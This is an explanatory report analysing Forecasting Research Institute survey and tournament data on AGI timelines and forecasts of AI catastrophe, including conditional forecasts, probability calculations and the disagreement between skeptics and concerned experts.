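# Forecasting Research Institute data on whether earlier AGI raises the risk of catastrophe

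## The 2022 tournament and its forecasts of AI timelines and AI catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that could do nearly all the work people now do. Some researchers think AGI could kill a large part or all of humanity, and many of them think the danger is greater the sooner it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting and how to improve it. Since 2022, it has collected probabilities from specialists and "superforecasters" on when advanced AI will arrive and whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters are people whose short-run forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

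People use the idea that earlier AGI is more dangerous to mean three separate claims, and whether the answers support it depends on which claim is meant. One is the arrival claim, that a world with AGI is riskier than a world without it. Nearly everyone who sees any danger in AI accepts this claim, which doesn't involve dates.

Forecasters usually give the risk of catastrophe up to a fixed year such as 2100. The exposure claim is that an AGI that arrives earlier has more years before that date in which to do harm. Suppose that AGI, once built, brought a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year. The risk by 2100 would then be 1 − 0.999^60, about 5.8%, if AGI arrived in 2040, and 1 − 0.999^20, about 2%, if it arrived in 2080. The yearly risk is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the forty extra years.

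The preparation claim is that earlier AGI is more dangerous in itself, because safety researchers, companies and governments have had less time to prepare. The yearly risk of catastrophe would then be higher if AGI arrived in 2040 than if it arrived in 2080. This claim matters most to anyone who argues for a slower pace, because it is the only one on which waiting makes AGI safer instead of moving the danger past the end of the forecast period.

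### How the tournament worked

FRI's first large study of these questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural causes, along with dozens of shorter-term developments. Published sources disagree on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post Hadshar co-wrote with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, as does Hadshar's companion post on AI risk. But the companion post also reports answers from 88 superforecasters on AI catastrophe, so the correct counts must be the 89 superforecasters and 80 experts given by Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with FRI.

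The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. They had either earned the label in a 2015 study or ranked at the top of later contests. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found its experts by advertising and by approaching university departments, research labs and organisations that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). In comments on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers quote the full report as saying that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter also gives drop-out rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The experts were therefore people willing to spend months debating existential risk, and their median forecasts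 may be higher than those of AI researchers in general.

Participants went through four stages. They began by making individual forecasts and writing down their reasons. Later they joined teams, debated, settled on a team forecast and wrote a shared summary of the best case for it, the arguments for higher and lower answers, and the points still in dispute. FRI reports the medians of the forecasts participants held at the final stage. It paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and also scored well.

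Questions that resolve within two years are easy to score, but a forecaster in 2022 can't be rewarded for being right about 2100. For questions running past 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own probability and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, with closer predictions earning higher scores. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters all expect each other to aim for the truth, their best guess about the others' answers is also their best guess about the question itself. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to predict one another and scored others on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group. This is decent evidence for questions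 of that kind, but much weaker evidence for questions on which no forecaster has ever had feedback. A participant in the XPT could also privately believe 12%, predict that superforecasters would answer 2%, and get a good score for the prediction.

FRI also wanted to see whether the two sides could persuade each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

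### Dates for advanced AI

FRI used two stand-ins for AGI in the tournament. One was "advanced AI", a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions from many fields of expertise, solve programming problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. For the other, forecasters estimated the year by which Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists.

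After the tournament, FRI sent participants a "postmortem" survey with more direct questions. In this survey, AGI meant either cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour or AI that transforms the world as profoundly as such systems would. Transformative AI (TAI) meant a world in which real GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any previous year. The table gives group medians.

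| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI, year with a 50% chance | 2060 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AGI by 2070 (postmortem) | 13% | 20% |
| TAI by 2070 (postmortem) | 3.75% | 15% |

Some of these groups are very small. The experts' 9% for 2030 is the median of five people's forecasts, and nine experts gave dates for advanced AI. The postmortem answers come from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. Individual uncertainty was also large. The superforecasters' 90% range for advanced AI ran from 2035 to 2120, and the AI experts' from 2029 to 2100. Discussion brought the superforecasters' dates closer together. Their standard deviation fell by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

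The forecasts varied more with the definition of advanced AI than with the forecasters' expertise. Superforecasters gave a 50% chance that a system would pass the four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and less than a 4% chance of TAI. These forecasts can be consistent, because passing tests is a lower bar than replacing human labour, and replacing labour need not make the world economy grow by 15% in a year. The answers to the Bostrom question are harder to reconcile with the rest. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 on that question, which is higher than their 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Either they expected Bostrom to apply a looser standard than FRI's, or the change of question shifted their answers.

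Some answers contradict one another. Growth above 15% in some year must be at least as likely before 2100 as before 2070, but in the same survey the AI experts' median probability was 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. The superforecasters' median also fell, from 3.75% to 3%. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it even odds by 2070. Hadshar notes that the postmortem survey offered no rewards and no discussion. It also ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people may have answered it after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

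FRI also checked the forecasts against a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when the computing power needed to train TAI will become affordable. With the superforecasters' forecasts as some of its inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, roughly nine times the chance they gave when asked directly. This doesn't prove them wrong, because they were free to reject the model and FRI kept Cotra's assumption about how much computing TAI requires. But it makes it hard to treat any one of these dates as the definitive superforecaster timeline, and comparing early AGI with late AGI requires using one definition throughout.

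### Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

In the risk questions, "AI catastrophe" meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. "AI extinction" meant AI causing human extinction or reducing the population below 5,000. The medians follow, with the number of respondents in brackets.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
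| AI catastrophe | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Each row shows cumulative probabilities, which cannot fall as the deadline gets later, so the rise along a row is not evidence that earlier AGI is worse.

The gap between the experts and the superforecasters narrows at longer horizons. For catastrophe, the experts' figure is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about seven times for 2050 and between five and six times for 2100. For extinction, the ratio falls from 200 to about 37 and then to eight over the same dates. This narrowing is consistent with the groups disagreeing partly about when dangerous AI will arrive, because a long enough horizon includes both groups' expected dates. But if they disagreed only about timing, the gap should nearly close by 2100,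 and it does not. FRI later addressed this directly by asking for estimates of the risk if AGI arrives by 2070.

Very small probability estimates deserve some suspicion. In a separate survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when FRI asked for odds (one in so many) instead of percentages, according to the discussion under FRI's announcement. An FRI employee, speaking personally in that discussion, thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, who had firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a weaker effect could greatly distort a figure like 0.0001%.

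The teams' written arguments connect timelines with risk more directly than their forecasts do. According to Hadshar's summary, the teams mainly disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in the period at all, and whether it would have any plausible means of killing so many people. The first dispute concerns the arrival claim, since AI cannot kill anyone by 2050 if nobody has built it by then. Some teams came closer to the preparation claim. They argued that safety work was advancing more slowly than AI itself, and that a sudden jump in capability would leave only a few attempts at getting AI's goals right and make it hard for people to stay in control. Others answered that AI safety is a growing field and that AI systems may help with it. This was an argument for lower risk, but it also gives a reason to prefer later AGI, because an extra decade would allow more safety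 work if the field keeps growing.

The participants with the best reciprocal scores, which measure skill at predicting other forecasters, gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), the median was 1.82% for AI catastrophe by 2100 and 0.088% for AI extinction. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the medians were 3% and 0.24%, respectively a quarter and less than a tenth of the medians for all AI experts. If people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting real events, these lower estimates deserve extra weight.

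There are good reasons to doubt that it does in this case. The top fifth of AI experts is only five people. Superforecasters beat experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; the two groups predicted experts' forecasts about equally well. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social circle and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know their friends' opinions. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range AI-risk forecasts. When more than half the participants are superforecasters with low estimates, anyone with a low estimate can score well by assuming that others share it, whether or not it is correct.

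### What had resolved by 2025

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) summarises how each group did. Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

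| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. Superforecasters had expected AI to win gold in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Experts' forecasts were clearly more accurate than superforecasters' on all four outcomes, but these amount to little more than one observation because the same general improvement in language models drove all four.

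Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts had almost identical accuracy, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extrapolated the current trend. The experts (different people in each field) had expected more technological change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. For example, removal of carbon dioxide directly from the air reached 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2024, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

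If the forecasters expected progress on mathematics tests to be too slow, they may well have expected AGI too late. Their risk forecasts were not necessarily too low as well, since FRI found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run risk forecasts. The correlations were all close to zero. This is a limited test of judgement about AI, because the accuracy scores combine AI questions with questions on topics such as hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Karger and colleagues also found that strong AI-risk proponents gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, so short-range questions could hardly distinguish them from less worried participants. FRI's 2023 follow-up study looked for short-range questions that could. The next batch of XPT questions, including the one about Bostrom, resolves in 2030.

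### The expert panel of 2026

FRI's current expert forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public described in *Introducing LEAP*. Its AGI timelines are much shorter than those from 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the April and May 2026 wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, experts put it at 2050 and superforecasters at 2047. Together, the superforecasters' two answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, whereas the 2022 superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. Part of the change comes from the definition, which in 2022 covered human labour of every kind. LEAP's AGI has to outperform very good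 professionals at nearly all *non-physical* work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The risk estimates have not risen as timelines have shortened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in LEAP's May and June 2026 wave, experts gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The XPT's AI experts had given 0.35%, 5% and 12%. Both studies set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but LEAP specifies a catastrophe *directly* caused by AI, which may lead some forecasters to leave out disasters in which AI was only a contributing factor. The studies differ more in who answered. LEAP draws on prominent AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, while FRI recruited some of the XPT's experts through organisations concerned with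 existential risk. The lower figures are therefore not evidence that anyone became less worried between 2022 and 2026.

The same wave bears more directly on the preparation claim than anything in the tournament, because FRI asked for estimates of the risk under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

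| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would reach the 10% threshold, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first. FRI also ran a milder version of the comparison on an ensemble of AI models. When FRI had each model assume that AI capabilities six months ahead would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the model's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

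The exposure claim cannot easily explain a fivefold difference in risk by 2100. Suppose slow progress only delayed the same danger. Experts put the slow world's risk by 2050 at 1%, which the rapid world reaches by 2030, so the delay would be twenty years. The slow world's risk by 2100 should then equal the rapid world's risk by 2080, which is 8% if risk rises in a straight line from the experts' 5% by 2050 to their 10% by 2100. The experts gave 2%. Part of the gap presumably reflects a chance that AGI never arrives in the slow world. To explain the whole gap, the chance of AGI arriving there would have to be about one in four, but a few weeks earlier the panel had put the overall chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%. Better preparation is a plausible explanation for the rest. However, the calculation relies on medians from people who may not have reasoned so consistently, and FRI asked them about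 the pace of progress up to 2030, not the date of AGI.

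## How the risk forecasts change when AGI is assumed to arrive

If earlier AGI is more dangerous, people who expect it sooner should tend to give higher estimates of the risk. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts expected AGI sooner than superforecasters did and gave higher risk estimates, but the two groups differed far less on timing than on risk. The experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance, and the superforecasters gave it 13%. If the groups had agreed on how dangerous AGI would be, the experts' forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 should have been roughly one and a half times the superforecasters'. It was eight times as high, at 3% against 0.38%. Timelines explain more of the gap if transformative AI (TAI) is the event that matters, because the experts gave it four times the superforecasters' probability (15% against 3.75%). Even then, the experts' extinction forecast is about twice as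 high as the difference in timelines would explain.

Short-term forecasts explain little of the gap. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only over long ranges, and FRI found surprisingly high agreement between them and the least worried on 45 shorter-term indicators. FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* adds that AI experts expected some capabilities somewhat sooner than other participants did, and gave higher probabilities to large later effects such as very fast economic growth. The most and least worried participants could still have disagreed about the 2040s or 2050s, since people who expect the same progress by 2030 may differ on how much more AI must improve before it can replace human workers.

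Karger and Kuusela (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts of AI's effects on the economy. Most of the variance in experts' answers came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less came from different beliefs about the pace of progress.

### The postmortem answers

Asking the same people for the risk with and without an assumption about AGI is more informative than comparing people with different timelines, because those people also disagree about other things. FRI didn't do this in the tournament, but its postmortem survey included some conditional questions, which ask for the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. The table gives the medians Hadshar reports for 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts (21 for the first row).

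| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption (from the tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

By FRI's reading, superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 when they assume AGI or TAI by 2070. The experts' forecast triples when they assume AGI and rises by half when they assume TAI. FRI also points out that the superforecasters' forecast rises more than tenfold if the extinction deadline moves to 2200 as well, but some of that increase would come from the extra century alone.

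The first row covers only people who also answered the survey, which is why its figures are lower than the 0.38% and 3% for everyone in the tournament. Comparing the same people is right, but the result depends heavily on that choice. Compared with the full group's 0.38%, the superforecasters' 1% would be an increase by a factor of about 2.6.

### Extinction from AI or from any cause

A bigger problem with FRI's reading is that FRI asked different questions in the tournament and the survey. In the tournament, it asked about extinction caused by AI. In the survey, it told people to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and then asked for "the probability of human extinction" by 2100 or 2200. It named no cause and gave no further definition. Hadshar describes the definitions as slightly different but still labels the survey answers as AI extinction risk.

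The difference may account for the entire rise. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had also asked tournament participants about extinction by 2100 from all causes. The superforecasters' median was 1%, and FRI gives 6% for the median expert. The two groups later gave the same figures when told to assume AGI by 2070. If respondents took the survey question literally, the assumption of AGI did not change their median forecasts.

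The survey question asked about extinction in general, not just from AI, and that wording may have raised the answers more than it should. The superforecasters' median forecasts for extinction from nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroid impacts add up to about 0.09%, so including those causes should raise an answer by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But people don't seem to build up their answers this way. When FRI asked the superforecasters about all causes at once, they gave 1%, more than twice the 0.47% total of their separate forecasts, including the one for AI. Some of the excess may stand for dangers FRI didn't list.

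The experts' answers are harder to explain by the wording alone. Assuming TAI, they put extinction by 2100 at 3%, half the tournament's 6%. If both figures cover all causes, AI experts thought an AI-driven economic boom would make extinction much less likely, which would be strange when they had already put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%. But the 6% may include forecasts from experts on other risks, so it may be the wrong baseline for AI experts.

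Some respondents probably gave the risk from AI alone, and others the risk from all causes. For superforecasters, the medians therefore show only that the effect of assuming AGI is somewhere between no increase and a more than fourfold increase.

### Separating the risk with AGI from the risk without it

Suppose FRI's reading is right and the survey answers are about AI alone. The unconditional forecast of 0.225% is then an average over worlds with AGI by 2070 and worlds without it, weighted by how likely each is. Writing *x* for the risk of AI extinction by 2100 if AGI has not arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' medians give:

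0.225% = 13% × 1% + 87% × *x*

This makes *x* about 0.11%, so AI-caused extinction would be around nine times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it. This ratio is larger than FRI's fourfold rise because the unconditional forecast already includes the chance of AGI. For AI experts, the equation is 2% = 20% × 6% + 80% × *x*, which makes *x* 1% and the ratio six.

A single forecaster's probabilities have to satisfy this equation to be consistent. Medians don't, because the person with the median forecast on one question is often not the person with the median forecast on another. Consider three forecasters who all think that extinction from AI is impossible without AGI by 2070:

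| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Extinction if AGI | Extinction if no AGI | Extinction overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| C | 80% | 2% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Median | 20% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

All three are consistent. But anyone who saw only the medians for AGI, extinction given AGI and extinction overall would solve 1% = 20% × 2% + 80% × *x* and conclude that the group saw a 0.75% risk without AGI, when the true figure is zero. The superforecasters' 0.11% could be wrong in the same way. It also combines tournament forecasts with answers to a later survey that offered no rewards for accuracy.

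The remedy is to work out *x* for each person before taking a median. FRI did this in its 2023 follow-up study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024). The researchers asked participants to forecast the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe if a given event happened by 2030, and inferred each person's forecast if it did not.

### Early AGI against late AGI

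Even a ninefold difference between the forecasts would only support the claim that a world with AGI is riskier than a world without it. "AGI by 2070" covers arrival in 2030 and in 2069 without distinguishing between them. The alternative includes worlds where AGI arrives in 2085 or never arrives. Someone who believed that the arrival date doesn't affect how dangerous AGI is could have given the same answers as the superforecasters.

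If FRI had asked for the risk by 2100, it would have distorted the comparison between AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2070, because the earlier AGI would have had forty more years to do harm. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the risk by 2100 would be about 6.8% for AGI in 2030 and 3.0% for AGI in 2070. Asking for the risk within thirty years of AGI's arrival would avoid this, because the same annual risk would give 3.0% in both cases. If people still gave a higher figure for 2030, they would have to think earlier AGI was more dangerous for some reason other than the extra years.

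The distortion from a fixed deadline depends on how the danger is spread over the years after AGI arrives. FRI asked about risk by both 2100 and 2200, which gives some indication of that spread. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters put the risk at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, an increase of about 0.02 percentage points a year. At that rate, the 1% they gave for 2100 would take about fifty years to build up. Their answers therefore look like a constant yearly risk that starts around 2050, in which case a fixed deadline would distort the comparison a great deal.

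The AI experts' risk forecast rises only from 6% to 7%, or about 0.01% a year. At that rate, the risk would take nearly six centuries to reach 6%, so the experts must have placed most of the danger in the first decades after AGI arrives. A few more decades with AGI before 2100 would therefore add little risk. If these experts also think earlier AGI is worse, their reason is more likely to be the state of the world when it arrives, including how well people have prepared, than the extra time.

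This inference is weaker for the superforecasters. If they were forecasting extinction from any cause, the steady rise in their forecasts could partly reflect the risk of wars and pandemics in the 22nd century. If the experts were too, the inference would be stronger for them, because other causes would account for some of the one percentage point they added after 2100.

### AGI as a cause and AGI as a sign

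A better-designed question about dates would still get ambiguous answers, because people can interpret the assumption in two ways. Someone asked to assume that AGI arrives in 2035 can read this causally, taking the world they now expect, moving the arrival of AGI to 2035, and predicting what follows. They can also read it evidentially and consider what else is probably true of a world in which AGI arrived by 2035.

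*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the difference with an election. Suppose forecasters say that the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. They may think that Democratic policies harm the economy, or that voters turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad. In the second case, the forecast is correct but gives no reason to vote for anyone else.

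AGI forecasts have the same problem. Hadshar summarises the tournament teams' arguments about timelines, including that a war could start an AI arms race and bring AGI sooner, that people might deliberately slow AI development, and that some other catastrophe might interrupt it. Each of these could affect the risk of extinction as well as the date AGI arrives. If early AGI usually comes from an arms race, a forecaster could give it a high risk because countries in an arms race take less care. Delaying AGI without ending the arms race might then do little good. Some links work in the other direction. For example, assuming that AGI arrived by 2070 means assuming that nothing wiped out humanity first, which slightly lowers the risk from other causes.

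The evidential reading is natural for someone who wants to know how worried to be if they learn that AGI has arrived early. Anyone deciding whether to slow AI down needs the causal reading, because they want to know what the delay itself would change. In its postmortem question, FRI told people to assume AGI by 2070 but didn't specify either reading.

The evidential reading most easily explains some results of FRI's 2023 study. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants for the risk "conditional on this question resolving positively". For both the skeptical and the concerned group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. A change of opinion among a few forecasters could hardly cause a catastrophe. The researchers favor the explanation that participants would take it as a sign that surprising new information had emerged.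 People who answer conditional questions this way would probably treat an early AGI as evidence too. They might conclude, for example, that AGI was easier to build than they had thought and that more groups would soon have it.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) publishes its conditional forecasts from AI models in the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a website of catastrophic risk forecasts that it launched in September 2026. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. FRI picks the models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. Each week, every model searches the web, reads sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four.

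In the first published forecasts, from 10 September 2026, the models gave an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that the 2050 forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The medians for 2050 and 2100 are more than twice those of FRI's current expert panel and close to the 5% and 12% that the tournament's AI experts forecast in 2022. The agreement with the tournament may not be independent, because the models search for sources before they answer and could easily have found its results.

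AIRO's conditional forecasts are about the pace of progress. Each model forecasts the best score any AI will have on the capabilities index in six months, then forecasts the risks if the score is higher or lower than its median forecast. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. The 1.42-fold rise mentioned earlier, for scores at the 75th percentile, would take the headline figure for 2030 from 0.47% to about 0.67%. If a model's forecasts are consistent, its risk forecast must also fall below its headline figure in some of the slower scenarios.

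This is closer to a question about timing than anything in the postmortem survey, but the 2030 deadline has the same problem as the 2100 deadline. Between 2030 and 2050, the risk the models forecast rises by about 0.28 percentage points a year on average. If faster progress simply brought the same dangers forward by about nine months, the risk by 2030 would rise by the same 0.2 points, even if AI were no more dangerous when it arrived. A similar proportional rise in the forecasts for 2100 would be much harder to explain this way, since nine months matter little over such a long period.

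AI models may also struggle with conditional questions. A model matched superforecasters on ordinary questions in July 2026 on ForecastBench, FRI's test of forecasting skill. But Alexander, who spoke to people at FRI, writes that the models FRI tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand the idea. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, and wouldn't guess how they compared with an average smart person. FRI is working on a benchmark that should give a clearer answer.

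Alexander notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. If AIRO's models make the same mistake, actual progress may be closer to their 75th percentile forecast than to their median, and the higher risk estimate may be more relevant.

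Models might eventually be better than people at separating causes from signs. A forecaster could estimate the risk for every combination of the other relevant factors, such as whether there is an arms race or strict regulation, and then compare cases that differ only in the date of AGI. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI with enough computing power. Alexander says that at least one company already tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. FRI is testing causal forecasts in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcome differs. Real events are harder to predict than a game, so good results in *Freeciv* would be only preliminary evidence that models can do the same for AGI.

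## Why skeptics and concerned experts disagree about when AI becomes dangerous

After four months of discussion, the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction, and critics offered simple explanations for the gap. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had not seriously encountered the arguments for AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird wrote that team discussion seemed to decline over time. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, more time and better-informed opponents should have brought the two sides closer.

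FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues describe it in full, and *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter account in *Risk Analysis*. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

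### How the study worked

FRI recruited eleven "skeptics" from tournament participants who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had argued well for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the eleven "concerned" places, FRI sought people it expected to put that chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first candidates. FRI then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

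FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the results can't show how common either view is. The concerned participants came largely through the funder's staff and the effective altruism movement, so they may share assumptions that other concerned researchers don't.

The skeptics began with a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for events that might change their forecasts. FRI moderated about 35 of these calls, and the debate continued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

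In a survey at the end of the study, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and their lists mostly matched. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. But a commenter on FRI's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' list of arguments for concern left out an important one that the concerned group had included, which is that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The skeptics may therefore have understood the individual arguments better than the assumption behind them.

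### Small changes in two months

The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and one corrected a typing error.

Some of these changes had little to do with the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who became less worried cited policy responses. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because the change in public opinion had made people more likely to coordinate, or to slow or stop research on AI capabilities. The other three gave other reasons or none. One, for example, had come to think it more likely that AI would take control without killing everyone.

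The three who cited policy offer some support for the preparation claim. If political attention can halve someone's forecast, that person must think the danger depends heavily on what people do before advanced AI arrives. But they may not think a later date is safer unless they also expect the extra years to bring more political attention.

Some of the skeptics' reasons also concerned timing. One skeptic raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% because they worried about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior. Another guessed that there was a 50% chance they would change their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards, and then realised that this meant the forecast was already too low.

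Small changes in belief are common in studies of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars it surveyed described updating their beliefs somewhat, 24% described no updating, and 41% called the matter complicated. Those scholars could often run new studies together. FRI's participants could only exchange arguments about events decades away, so much larger changes would have been surprising.

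### Capable AI this century, danger much later

The groups agreed closely on when AI will become very capable. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked concerned experts and skeptics when AI will have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

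Some participants didn't think displacement would necessarily be bad, but FRI also asked about harm. It combined several severe outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and well-being in the median country falling below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of these outcomes happens in a given period.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
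|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None of them by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

FRI interprets the last row as total risks of 30% and 40%. Adding the risks for the three periods instead gives 39.6% and 39%. The skeptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median. By either total, the groups disagree much more about when AI will do severe harm than about whether it will. About nine-tenths of the concerned group's risk falls before 2100, compared with a fifth of the skeptics'.

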